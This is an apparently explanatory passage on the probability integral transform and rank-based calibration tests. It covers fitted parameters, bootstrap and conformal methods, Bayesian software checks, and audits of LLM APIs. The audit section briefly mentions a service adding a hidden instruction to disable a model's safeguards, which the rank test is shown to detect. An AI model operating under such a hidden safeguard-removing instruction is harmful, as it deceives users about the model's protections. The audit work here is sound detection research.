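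Fitting the standard deviation as well makes the values even more regular. The normal scores are then (x − x̄)/s, where x̄ is the sample mean and s the sample standard deviation. Their mean is exactly 0 and their sample variance is exactly 1, even if the data are strongly skewed, so a test that checks only the mean and variance could never reject the model.

*The Probability Integral Transformation When Parameters Are Estimated from the Sample* (David and Johnson, 1948) showed that when the location, or both the location and scale, are fitted, the distribution of the transformed values depends on the family (normal, exponential and so on) but not on the true parameter values. For the normal family, the transformed values depend on the data only through (x − x̄)/s, which doesn't change if we add a constant to every observation or multiply them all by a positive constant. One table of critical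 values can therefore be used for every normal distribution, but another family needs its own table.

David and Johnson also found that each transformed value appears to become uniform as the sample grows. That does not rescue the usual tests. The table gives the gap that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic must exceed at the 5 per cent level, first for a normal distribution specified in advance and then for one with a fitted mean and standard deviation:

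| Observations | Specified in advance | Fitted to the same data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.410 | 0.262 |
| 20 | 0.294 | 0.192 |
| 30 | 0.24 | 0.159 |
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.089 |

The middle column comes from Massey (1951), *The Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test for Goodness of Fit*, and the right column from Abdi and Molin (2007), *Lilliefors/Van Soest's test of normality*. At every sample size, the threshold for a fitted distribution is about two thirds of the threshold for a fully specified one. As the sample grows, the fitted cdf and the sample's own cdf approach the true cdf at the same rate, so fitting keeps reducing the measured gap by about the same share.

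An analyst who tests a fitted normal distribution using the thresholds for a specified distribution will seldom reject it. With 20 observations, a gap of 0.25 exceeds the 1 per cent threshold for a fitted normal distribution (0.223) but not even the 10 per cent threshold for a specified distribution (0.264).

Massey, who had already noticed the problem, drew 100 samples of ten normal observations and fitted a line to each by eye on probability paper. Only one sample exceeded the published 20 per cent threshold, when about 20 should have. In 1967, Hubert Lilliefors and J. van Soest independently computed thresholds for the fitted case from 1,000 simulated samples of each size. Dallal and Wilkinson (1986), in *An Analytic Approximation to the Distribution of Lilliefors's Test Statistic for Normality*, corrected Lilliefors's table, and Abdi and Molin's version uses 100,000 samples of each size.

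### Testing on new data

The obvious remedy is to fit the distribution on some observations and test it on others. This removes the excess regularity, but the fitted parameters are still only estimates. Suppose an analyst fits a normal distribution to five observations and looks at how often outcomes fall outside its central 90 per cent interval:

| Outcome tested | Predictive distribution | Share outside |
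|---|---|---|
| One of the five | Fitted normal | 2.7% |
| A new observation | Fitted normal | 21% |
| A new observation | Student's t | 10% |

For a new observation, the fitted normal is too narrow because it ignores the uncertainty in its own mean and standard deviation. The exact result for n earlier observations is that

(x − x̄) / (s √(1 + 1/n))

follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Putting this ratio through the cdf of that distribution gives an exactly uniform value.

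A long test period also causes problems because every test value shares the same estimation error. If an analyst estimates a mean from 100 observations and tests the fitted distribution on 1,000 new ones, a 5 per cent test of the mean score rejects about 55 per cent of the time, even though the data are normal with the assumed standard deviation. Fitting on 10,000 observations reduces this to 6 per cent.

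Whether those rejections are mistakes depends on the question. Pournaderi distinguishes the hypothesis that an issued forecast is correct from the hypothesis that the data come from some member of the fitted family. A forecast with a slightly wrong mean is incorrect, so its user has no reason to object to the rejection, but someone who wants to know whether the data are normal has reason to.

Holding data back is wasteful in small samples, so Bayesian analysts often leave out one observation at a time. They fit the model to the other n − 1, compute the PIT value of the one left out, and repeat for each observation. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, show that this counteracts the tendency of PIT values to fall too close to one half, but leaves the values dependent, because any two fits share almost all their data.

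The normal distribution with a known standard deviation of 1 shows the dependence exactly. The correct prediction for the missing observation is centred on the average of the others and has variance 1 + 1/(n − 1), so each PIT value is uniform. But the normal scores work out as

√(n/(n − 1)) · (xᵢ − x̄),

and these always add up to zero. A test of their mean can never reject.

Tesso and Vehtari prove that the correlation between two values falls in proportion to 1/n. They conclude that the dependence vanishes in large samples, which is true of any single pair. But in the normal example the correlation is −1/(n − 1) and the number of pairs grows with n², so the scores still cancel in a sample of any size. The problem is worse for models with many parameters relative to the number of observations.

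Their remedy is to give each value, or each position in the sorted list of values, a p-value and combine these p-values with a rule that allows for dependence between them. The rule converts each p-value to tan((0.5 − p)π), averages the results and compares the average with a Cauchy distribution. Its tails are so heavy that correlation barely affects the chance of a very large average. The approximation therefore works at small significance levels such as 5 per cent, but the combined p-value is not uniform across its whole range.

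### The parametric bootstrap

An analyst who wants to keep all the data for both fitting and testing can simulate the effect of the fit, as Kheifets and Velasco do in their tests for ordinal and count models:

1. Fit the model and compute the test statistic.
2. Simulate a new data set of the same size from the fitted model.
3. Fit the model again to the simulated data and recompute the statistic.
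4. Repeat the simulation B times, and count how many simulated statistics are at least as large as the real one.

The p-value is (1 + count)/(B + 1). The 1 is added in both places to include the real statistic, which under a correct model is one more draw alongside the B simulated ones. Pournaderi points out that a common shortcut, interpolating the 5 per cent point of the simulated values, rejects a correct model slightly too often. For p-value statistics and B = 199, it does so 5.45 per cent of the time.

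The refitting in the third step is essential. Without it, the simulation reproduces the thresholds for a distribution specified in advance, which are about 50% too large in the normal example.

The bootstrap is exact when the distribution of the statistic does not depend on the unknown parameters. David and Johnson's result shows that this holds for the fitted normal, so Lilliefors's table is in effect a set of bootstrap results that can be reused. For most other models the bootstrap is approximate, because it simulates from the estimated parameters instead of the true ones, and it needs a reasonably large sample.

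### O'Reilly and Quesenberry's conditional transform

A third approach changes the transform itself. *The Conditional Probability Integral Transformation ...* (O'Reilly and Quesenberry, 1973) conditions on a sufficient statistic, which is a summary that holds all the information in the data about the unknown parameters. For a normal distribution, the sample mean and variance together are sufficient. Given this statistic, the distribution of the data does not depend on the parameters, so they don't need to be estimated. However, n observations then yield fewer than n uniform values.

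For the normal distribution the method amounts to comparing each observation with the ones before it, using the Student's t formula above. Suppose the first three observations are 4, 6 and 11. The first two have mean 5 and standard deviation 1.41, so the third gives

(11 − 5) / (1.41 × √1.5) = 3.46.

With only two earlier observations there is 1 degree of freedom, and the cdf at 3.46 is 0.91. A fitted normal distribution would have given 0.99999. The fourth observation is then compared with the first three, and so on. The first two observations only start the process, so n − 2 values remain, and these are exactly uniform and independent in samples of any size.

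Quesenberry's *Analyzing Uniform Residuals for Misspecification of a Linear Regression Model* extends this to regression, where n observations and p coefficients give n − p − 1 uniform values. One example predicts the value of farm land in 25 Iowa counties in 1920 from five variables, including corn yield. With an intercept, the model has six coefficients, which leaves 18 uniform values. Neyman's smooth test of these values gives a p-value of 0.665, which is no evidence against the regression model.

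The transform requires a family with a convenient sufficient statistic, which many modern models lack. The results also depend on the order of the observations, so two analysts who list the same counties in different orders may reach different conclusions, although each test has the correct error rate. Quesenberry adds that an outlier near the end of the list is somewhat easier to detect than one near the beginning, because it is compared with a better estimate.

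### When only simulated draws are available

Many predictive distributions have no formula for their cdf. A weather model or a Bayesian program instead produces m random draws, and the natural check is to count how many lie below the outcome.

If the outcome and the m draws come independently from the same continuous distribution, they are interchangeable, so the outcome is equally likely to take any position among them. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the number of draws below the outcome, R, is therefore uniform on 0, 1, …, m, with probability 1/(m + 1) for each value.

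Using the empirical cdf instead gives each draw a probability of 1/m and makes the PIT value R/m. This takes only m + 1 values, so it is not exactly uniform on (0, 1), and with ten draws its variance is 0.100 instead of 0.083. Randomising the PIT does not change this. A continuous outcome almost never coincides with a draw, so the empirical cdf doesn't jump at the outcome and V has no effect.

The empirical cdf of draws from the correct distribution is also a slightly wrong forecast. With nine draws, one outcome in five falls outside their range, but the empirical cdf gives those outcomes zero probability. Resin and colleagues use this as an example of a forecast that has marginal calibration but not auto-calibration, and stress that such forecasts are common in practice.

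The exact solution is to spread each rank over an interval of width 1/(m + 1). Since R is uniform on its m + 1 values, (R + V)/(m + 1) is uniform on (0, 1).

For discrete outcomes, some draws may equal the outcome. Let B be the number of draws strictly below it and T the number tied with it. The tied group then has T + 1 members, including the outcome. If we put them in random order, the outcome is equally likely to have 0, 1, …, T of them before it. Call this number K. The rank is B + K, and the uniform value is (B + K + V)/(m + 1). But K + V is simply a uniform number between 0 and T + 1, so a single random number is enough:

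U = (B + V(1 + T)) / (m + 1).

Suppose nine draws from the asthma model consist of five mild attacks, three moderate and one severe, and the real attack is moderate. Then B = 5 and T = 3, so U lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The model's own cdf would put it between 0.5 and 0.8. With more draws, B/(m + 1) approaches F(x−), T/(m + 1) approaches the jump in F at x, and the formula becomes the ordinary randomised PIT.

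Conformal prediction uses the same formula. It gives each of m past cases a score for how unusual it was, and then scores a possible label for the new case. The smoothed p-value of that label is

(number of higher scores + V(1 + number tied)) / (m + 1),

which is one minus the randomised rank, with 1 − V in place of V. For the correct label it is uniform, so the set of labels with p-values above 0.1 contains the correct one 90 per cent of the time. The version without V counts every tie in full and gives (1 + number at least as high)/(m + 1), the same expression as the bootstrap p-value.

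The proof assumes only that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. It holds even if the model behind the scores is poor. Uniform conformal p-values are therefore evidence that new cases resemble old ones, but they don't show whether the model's probabilities are right.

### Separate, shared and rolling draws

Each rank is uniform on its own, but the ranks are independent only if each outcome has its own set of draws. Banks often compare a whole year of returns with a single reference sample, so the ranks are not independent. *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform* (Lis, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank recommends PIT-based checks for validating banks' internal risk models, and that analysts often treat the resulting values as independent.

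When all the values are computed from the same reference sample, chance variation in that sample affects every one of them. With n outcomes and m reference draws, the typical gap between the sample cdf and the diagonal grows from about √(1/n) to √(1/n + 1/m). Lis simulated reference samples of 252 observations, about a year of trading days, and found that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic behaved almost exactly as it does in a two-sample test. When n = m, the typical gap is √2 times as wide as the usual thresholds assume, so a nominal 5 per cent test rejects a correct model about 31 per cent of the time. Using the two-sample thresholds corrects this.

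If each outcome has its own independent draws, the chance errors in the draws average out. Lis found that the sample cdf then varied about as much as it does with exact PIT values.

Many analysts instead use a rolling window, comparing each day's return with the previous 252. Neighbouring windows share all but one of their observations, and each outcome later becomes part of the reference sample. In Lis's simulations, the sample cdf of the resulting PIT values varied too little, especially when the test period was about as long as the window. At that length, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was practically uncorrelated with the one from exact PIT values. A growing window avoids the problem. If the returns are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each return's rank among all earlier ones is independent of the previous ranks.

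### Rank histograms for weather ensembles

Weather forecasters were among the first to use ranks in this way. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) traces the idea to Anderson in 1996 and Hamill in 2001, and its use in Bayesian statistics to Cook and colleagues in 2006. The rank histogram for an ensemble of m runs has m + 1 bars and should be flat if the observation is distributed like another run.

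With a good ensemble of nine runs, the observation should still fall outside their range 20 per cent of the time. If the weather's real standard deviation is twice that of the runs, the figure rises to about 48 per cent and the two end bars are much taller than the rest. Ties are common for rainfall. If the day is dry and six of the nine runs are dry too, no runs are below the observation (B = 0) and six tie with it (T = 6), so the randomised rank can fall anywhere between 0 and 0.7.

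### Checking Bayesian software

In Bayesian statistics, the analyst combines a prior distribution for the unknown parameters with the data to get a posterior distribution. Software usually approximates the posterior with random draws, and a programming error or a poor approximation can make the draws wrong. With real data, nobody knows the true parameters, so the draws can't be compared with them.

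*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) solves this by simulating the true parameter value as well. The analyst draws a parameter value θ from the prior, simulates data from the model with that value, and runs the software on the data to get m draws from the posterior. The analyst then records the rank of θ among those draws and repeats the process hundreds of times.

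Given the simulated data, θ follows the posterior distribution by definition. If the software works, the m draws follow it too, so all m + 1 numbers are interchangeable and the rank of θ is uniform. Each repetition has its own draws, so the ranks are also independent.

For example, let θ have a standard normal prior and let the data be one observation y, equal to θ plus standard normal noise. The posterior is normal with mean y/2 and variance ½. A programmer who confuses the variance with the standard deviation will draw from a distribution with standard deviation 0.5 instead of 0.71. The rank histogram is then U-shaped, and with many draws the 90 per cent intervals contain θ only about 76 per cent of the time.

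The draws need to be independent. Many programs produce them as a Markov chain, in which each draw starts from the one before and resembles it. In the extreme case where all m draws are identical, θ is either below or above all of them, so only the two end bars of the histogram have any entries. Weaker correlation has the same effect to a lesser degree, even if every draw has the right distribution. Talts and colleagues therefore recommend thinning the chain, for example by keeping only every tenth draw, so that the remaining draws are nearly independent.

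The number of draws matters too. *A Calibration Audit of a Gaia XP White-Dwarf Main-Sequence Binary Catalog* (2026) tested a program that estimates the properties of pairs of stars, using 300 simulated objects with 50 draws each. The rank R of the true value among the draws has 51 possible values, and R/50 lies between 0.05 and 0.95 for 45 of them. A perfectly calibrated program would therefore put the true value in that band 88.2 per cent of the time, not 90, and the audit used the lower figure as its benchmark. The 51 ranks also don't divide evenly into ten bins, so one bin gets six ranks and the others get five, whereas 49 draws would give every bin five.

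The same audit ran the test with four random seeds. The smallest p-values among six parameters for each seed were 0.101, 0.041, 0.015 and 0.075. Two of these are below 0.05, but the smallest of six independent p-values is below 0.05 about 26 per cent of the time when nothing is wrong, so this is weak evidence of a fault.

A check based on few simulations can miss large faults. *FPCA-Enhanced Simulation-Based Inference for Robust Type Ia Supernova Cosmology* (2026) used 200 simulations to check estimates of the densities of matter and dark energy in the universe. All ten histogram bars for each density lay inside the 99 per cent band around the expected count of 20. But such a band runs from about 9 to 31, so a bar could have a true frequency 30 per cent too high and still usually pass. The paper describes 200 as a modest number for such tests.

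Useless software can also pass. The Bayesian counterpart of the climatological forecaster is a program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior. Its ranks are exactly uniform because θ was drawn from the prior too.

*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák and colleagues, 2022) examines how the choice of quantity to rank affects which faults the check can detect. The analyst can rank any function of the parameters and the data instead of θ itself. One such function is the likelihood, which measures how well a parameter value explains the data. In the normal example, the likelihood is higher the closer θ is to y. If the program returns draws from the prior, the true θ has a higher likelihood than a draw in 70 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for correct draws, so the fault is now easy to see.

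Ranking one parameter at a time also doesn't check the relation between parameters. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) found uniform ranks for every parameter of a decision-making model in 999 simulations. It treats this result as strong evidence against many kinds of programming error, but not as proof that the joint distribution of the parameters is correct.

The ranks are also limited in that they are uniform only on average over the prior. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes that Bayesian intervals need not be calibrated for any single parameter value, and that the check takes a lot of computation because the software has to fit the model once per simulation. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) uses the simulations to adjust the posterior as well as to find faults, so that its intervals are roughly calibrated.

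### Forecasts several steps ahead

Ideal forecasts made more than one step ahead also give dependent PIT values. Suppose a price changes each day by an independent standard normal amount. The ideal forecast for five days ahead is normal, centred on today's price, with variance 5. Its error is the sum of the next five daily changes. The error of tomorrow's forecast includes four of those changes, so the normal scores of successive PIT values have a correlation of 0.8. The correlation falls to 0.6 for forecasts made two days apart and to zero for those made five days apart.

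Each PIT value is still exactly uniform, so in a long enough series the histogram is flat. But it settles down more slowly. For forecasts h days ahead, the variance of the mean score in a long series is h times as large as it would be for independent scores, because

1 + 2 × ((1 − 1/h) + (1 − 2/h) + … + 1/h) = h.

For five-day forecasts, 250 scores therefore give only as much information about the mean as 50 independent ones. A 5 per cent test that assumes independent scores rejects the ideal forecaster about 38 per cent of the time for five-day forecasts and about 17 per cent of the time for two-day forecasts. Berkowitz's test would reject the ideal five-day forecasts almost every time, because any correlation between successive scores counts against the forecaster.

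Diebold and colleagues' remedy for two-day forecasts, testing odd and even days separately, extends to any horizon. For five-day forecasts, the analyst splits the PIT values into five series, each containing every fifth value, so that the values within a series are independent. Each series is tested at the 1 per cent level, using a fifth of the data. Alternatively, for forecasts h days ahead, the analyst can keep the whole series and use a standard error that allows for correlation between PIT values fewer than h days apart. Correlation between values h or more days apart is still evidence against the forecasts, because the forecaster already knew the earlier outcome when issuing the later forecast.

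## How is the transform used on language models and other learned predictors?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program draws one. A whole response is therefore a draw from a probability distribution. That distribution is too large to write out. Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, for example, allows about 10¹⁵³ different responses of 30 tokens. But anyone who has the model can draw from the distribution repeatedly, which is enough to compute a rank.

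*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses such ranks to check whether a paid service runs the model it advertises. Many companies sell access to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download. The customer sends a prompt and receives text, but cannot see which model produced it. A company can save money by running a quantised version, which stores each parameter in fewer bits and may give worse answers.

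### One response against a hundred

The audit has six steps:

1. Choose n ordinary prompts. Zhu and colleagues drew 100 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
2. Send each prompt to the service once.
3. Draw m responses to the same prompt from a local copy of the advertised model, with the same settings. Here m was also 100.
4. Use the local copy to give every response a numerical score.
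5. Find the randomised rank of the service's score among the local scores for that prompt.
6. Test whether the n ranks are uniform.

If B local responses score lower than the service's and T tie with it, the rank is

r = (B + V·T)/m,

with a fresh V for each prompt. For example, if 62 local responses score lower, 5 tie and V = 0.4, then r = 0.640.

Dividing by m makes the ranks only approximately uniform. The exact formula, (B + V(1 + T))/(m + 1), would give 0.638 here. If the service runs the advertised model and no scores tie, the cdf of r stays within 1/(m + 1) of the diagonal. With 100 local responses that bound is 0.0099, and the 5 per cent threshold of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test falls that low only at about 19,000 prompts. With ten local responses, the threshold reaches the bound at about 220 prompts, so an auditor who uses few local responses should use the exact formula. *Calibrated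 Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators* (2026), which recalibrates programs that can only produce samples, does count the new case among the N + 1 values it ranks.

The test in the last step is the Cramér–von Mises test. With the ranks sorted so that r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest, its statistic is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)².

For uniform ranks, ω² exceeds 0.46 about one time in twenty.

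### Turning text into a number

Responses have no natural order, so the score has to supply one. Zhu and colleagues compared five scores, all based on the local copy's probabilities:

- the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability of the response;
- the token rank, which is each token's position in the list of possible next tokens, from most to least probable, averaged over the response;
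- the log-rank, which averages the logarithms of those positions;
- the entropy, which measures how uncertain the local copy was about the next token;
- the ratio of the log-likelihood to the log-rank.

The logarithm stops a single odd token from dominating the average. Suppose one 30-token response has 29 tokens ranked first and one ranked 1,000th, while another has 20 ranked first and 10 ranked second. Their average ranks are 34.3 and 1.3, but both have an average log-rank of 0.23.

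Each of the comparison's 500 trials used 10 random prompts and 50 completions per prompt from each of two models, such as Gemma-2-9B and its 4-bit version. For each score, Zhu and colleagues computed the AUROC, the probability that a random response from one model outscores a random response from the other, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means that neither model's responses tend to score higher. Across the pairs of models, the log-rank gave the values furthest from 0.5, so they adopted it.

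This AUROC equals the mean of the randomised rank, so the comparison favoured scores that move up or down when the model changes, which gives the histogram a slope. A score that only became more variable would have an AUROC near 0.5, although its U-shaped histogram would also show the change. If the histogram slopes evenly, the chance of rejection with 100 prompts is about 50 per cent at an AUROC of 0.56 and about 80 per cent at 0.58.

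### How much the test detects

The main comparison is with an earlier method from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which works on the text itself. It measures how similar two responses to the same prompt are by counting the positions where they have the same character or token. The test statistic is the average similarity among the service's responses, plus the average among the local ones, minus twice the average between the two groups. It should be near zero if both groups come from the same distribution. This is called a kernel test because the function that measures similarity is called a kernel.

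Zhu and colleagues allowed each method 100 calls to the service. The rank test used 100 prompts once each, and the kernel test used 10 prompts ten times each. In the simulations, a substitute model answered a fraction q of the calls and the genuine model answered the rest. The table gives the share of audits that rejected at the 5 per cent level, averaged over q from 0 to 1. A test that cannot detect the substitute scores about 0.05.

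| Substitute | Rank test | Kernel test | Pooled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |

The rank test is clearly better at finding 4-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, and only slightly better for Llama. No method reliably finds the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral.

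The last column shows why the scores have to be ranked within each prompt. The test there uses the same log-rank scores, but pools them over all prompts and compares the service's 100 with the local 10,000 in a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Some prompts lead to higher scores than others, whichever model answers. Since both samples cover the same prompts, their cdfs are closer together than those of two independent samples would be. The usual threshold is therefore too high, so the test rejects far less than 5 per cent of the time when the models differ little.

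On coding and mathematics prompts, again leaving out the 8-bit Gemma and Mistral, the rank test beat the kernel test in six of eight comparisons. (Zhu and colleagues count seven, but their table shows two wins for the kernel test.) Larger changes are easier to detect. When the service added a hidden instruction meant to switch off the model's safeguards, the rank test scored between 0.858 and 0.895, and the kernel test between 0.753 and 0.816. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned (trained further) Llama and Mistral on 500 examples of either harmless instructions or harmful questions and answers. The rank test detected the change during the first pass through the examples and beat both other tests throughout. It also had the highest power overall when one of five models replaced another.

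These results don't show which test is better in general. Gao and colleagues designed the kernel test for about 250 calls, and at that size it detected quantised models and watermarked ones, whose text carries a hidden statistical pattern, with a median power of 77.4 per cent. The rank test also used 10,000 local responses and the local copy's token probabilities. The kernel test needs only text from the two models being compared, so it can compare a closed model with the same model a month earlier, which the rank test can't.

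When the difference is small, Zhu and colleagues show that the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the average squared gap between the cdf of the ranks and the diagonal. If the substitute answers only a fraction q of the calls, every gap is multiplied by q. Auditing a service that uses the substitute for a quarter of its calls therefore takes about sixteen times as many prompts as auditing one that uses it for all of them.

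### Audits of live services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 combinations of provider and Llama model, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

Zhu and colleagues audited services that offered three other models. As a control, they also ran each model on a different graphics chip of their own. The table shows the percentage of audits that rejected:

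| Model | Where it ran | Rank test | Kernel test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Control | 9.4 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Nebius | 96.2 | 94.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Novita | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Control | 5.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Hugging Face | 18.8 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Control | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Nebius | 31.2 | 43.2 |

A service counts as different if it fails more than half of its audits, so the rank test flags only the two Llama services. This rule is lenient, because an unchanged model should fail only about 5 per cent of audits. Gemma on Nebius failed 31 per cent, which suggests a real difference too small for 100 prompts to detect reliably.

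The kernel test's Mistral result was a false alarm. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each response, which shifted every later character by one position, so the responses no longer matched. Restoring the space reduced the rejection rate from 100 to 21.1 per cent.

A rejection also doesn't identify the cause. The rank test responds to changes in temperature, which controls how often the program picks less probable tokens, and in the cut-off that excludes the least probable ones. An audit may therefore fail because the model was quantised, the settings were different or the software had a fault.

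### What a passed audit leaves open

The auditor needs a working local copy, which rules out closed models and makes the largest open ones expensive to check.

The test also cannot detect differences that do not affect the score. A three-token response with one third-ranked token and two top-ranked tokens has the same log-rank wherever the third-ranked token appears. A service could therefore give one such response far more often than the local copy does, and another far less often, while the ranks stayed uniform.

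Errors can also cancel between prompts. Zhu and colleagues argue that uniform ranks imply identical models if no two responses share a score. This holds for each prompt separately, but the audit pools one rank from each of 100 prompts. If the service's responses score too high on coding questions and too low on casual ones, the pooled ranks may still look uniform. The remedy, as with other pooled checks, is to test each type of prompt separately.

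### Gaussian processes: averaging over inputs

In a December 2025 study, Pion and Vazquez apply the transform to predictions of an unknown function that isn't random. A Gaussian process takes the function's exact values at n inputs and gives a normal distribution for its value at every other input. Engineers use such models to decide where to evaluate a function next when they can evaluate it only a limited number of times. The function has a single fixed value at each input, so there is no distribution of outcomes to compare with the prediction.

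The randomness comes from the choice of input. If the PIT is uniform over randomly drawn inputs, then for every u the function lies below its predicted u-quantile on a fraction u of the input space. The check must use new inputs, because at the n inputs where the function's value is already known, the predictive distribution puts all its probability on that value and every prediction interval contains it.

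They tried two corrections. The conformal one takes the standardised error of a possible new value and ranks it among the errors the model makes when each known point is left out in turn. The resulting cdf is a step function, so its PIT has to be randomised. The other correction keeps the predicted mean but replaces the normal curve with one whose width and tails are fitted to the same errors. For standard test functions, the table gives the largest gap between the cdf of the PIT values and the diagonal, measured on 4,000 new inputs and averaged over 100 repetitions. The last column is 0.87/√n, roughly the average of this gap for n independent uniform values.

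| Function | n | Uncorrected | Conformal | Fitted curve | 0.87/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 40 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Goldstein–Price | 40 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Hartman3 | 60 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Ackley4 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Dixon–Price4 | 80 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Rosenbrock6 | 120 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The corrections help most where the original predictions are poor. On Branin, the uncorrected 90 per cent intervals contained nearly every value, and the fitted curve reduced that share to 91 per cent. On Dixon–Price4, both corrections made the calibration slightly worse.

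None of the gaps is close to the roughly 0.014 that uniform values at 4,000 inputs would give. This is partly because the conformal method guarantees uniformity only on average over possible data sets. For one data set, the correction is calculated from n errors and is therefore subject to sampling error, and the conformal gaps are indeed close to the last column. The guarantee also requires the analyst to choose the model's settings on separate data, which Pion and Vazquez did not do in this comparison because splitting the data made the predictions less accurate.

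### Correcting the tail above a threshold

A flood planner may care only about what happens above a certain water level. Shahroudi and Kull (2026), in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, adapt the transform to this case. For an outcome above a threshold t fixed in advance, they define the excess PIT as

Z = (F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

This is the PIT under the forecast's distribution for outcomes above t. Even when the forecast is right, selecting cases by their outcome usually makes the PIT non-uniform, but the rescaling corrects for the selection and makes Z uniform. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) uses the same rescaling for outcomes in any interval.

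The correction learns two things from past forecasts. One is how often outcomes exceeded t when the forecast gave that event a probability p, which yields a corrected probability p′. The other is the cdf H of the past excess PIT values. Below t, the new forecast keeps its shape and only changes in total probability. Above t, it becomes

F′(y) = 1 − p′ + p′ · H((F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))).

Suppose a forecast gives a 10 per cent chance of exceeding t and a 5 per cent chance of exceeding a higher level y, so the excess PIT at y is 0.5. If recalibration on past data raises the chance of exceeding t to 14 per cent, and 40 per cent of past excess PITs were below 0.5, then F′(y) = 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.4 = 0.916, so the chance of exceeding y rises from 5 to 8.4 per cent.

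H(Z) is uniform by the theorem for continuous variables, provided H is continuous. If H has jumps, Shahroudi and Kull use the randomised PIT instead, though only in their theory and not in their experiments.

Their simulation has two equally common groups of forecasts, which give correct probabilities of exceeding t but have opposite errors within the tail. These errors cancel in the ordinary PIT, so a correction based on the whole histogram can't remove them. They don't cancel in the excess PIT, but only because the forecasts give different probabilities of exceeding t and are therefore stretched by different amounts. Tail error is measured as an average distance from the diagonal, combining how often outcomes exceed t with how far they exceed it. It was 6.48 percentage points after the general correction and 3.58 after the tail correction.

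On eight standard regression data sets, with t at the 90th percentile of the training outcomes, the tail correction reduced a neural network's average tail error from 17.4 to 13.6 points, while a general PIT correction reduced it to 16.5. The general correction did better over the whole distribution, reducing the error from 4.8 to 3.5 points, compared with 4.6 for the tail correction. The tail correction had the lower tail error in 80 of 120 paired comparisons.

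The correction is less reliable when there are few past exceedances. The 95 per cent error bound for the estimate of H is 0.30 with 20 exceedances and still 0.10 with 200. In simulations with very few exceedances, the correction could make forecasts worse unless Shahroudi and Kull shrank it towards no change.

### Time-series and scientific models

Developers now train large models on many series or simulations, then use them to forecast new ones. Several recent papers check these forecasts with the PIT, mostly without randomisation.

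*From Samples to Scenarios* (2025) tests a forecaster that issues a list of scenarios with probabilities. The PIT value is the total probability of the scenarios at or below the outcome. The histogram of these values was almost flat for exchange rates and had a mild hump for solar power, so the solar forecasts were somewhat too wide. The paper presents this as deliberate caution. A finite list of scenarios has a cdf with jumps, so even correct scenarios would give only approximately uniform values.

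Other papers reduce the histogram to one number. *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) covers models including ClimaX, a weather and climate model, and uses the area between the cdf of the PIT values and the diagonal. For a standard normal forecast whose mean is 0.5 too low, that area is 0.14. The ClimaX check pools PIT values from neighbouring locations, and these values are unlikely to be independent.

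*Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) uses the entropy of the PIT histogram as a share of its maximum, so a value near one indicates good calibration. This measure is hard to interpret because it can be close to one even when the bins are uneven. It is 0.986 for the asthma forecasts, whose ten bins held 8, 10 or 15 per cent of the values instead of 10 per cent each.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) measures the gap between the share of outcomes below each predicted quantile and that quantile's stated level. This amounts to evaluating the cdf of the PIT at a few points. Errors can cancel in a pooled average, so the paper also examines calibration in finer detail.

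### Sampling from a stated distribution

In related work from 2026, researchers give a language model a distribution, such as "normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1", and examine the numbers it produces. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, treat failure at this task as one of four kinds of miscalibration. They report that GPT-4o, an older model, may answer "7" more than 60 per cent of the time when a user asks for a random number from 1 to 10. They also describe models that correctly state a coin's 70 per cent chance of heads but don't produce heads at that rate.

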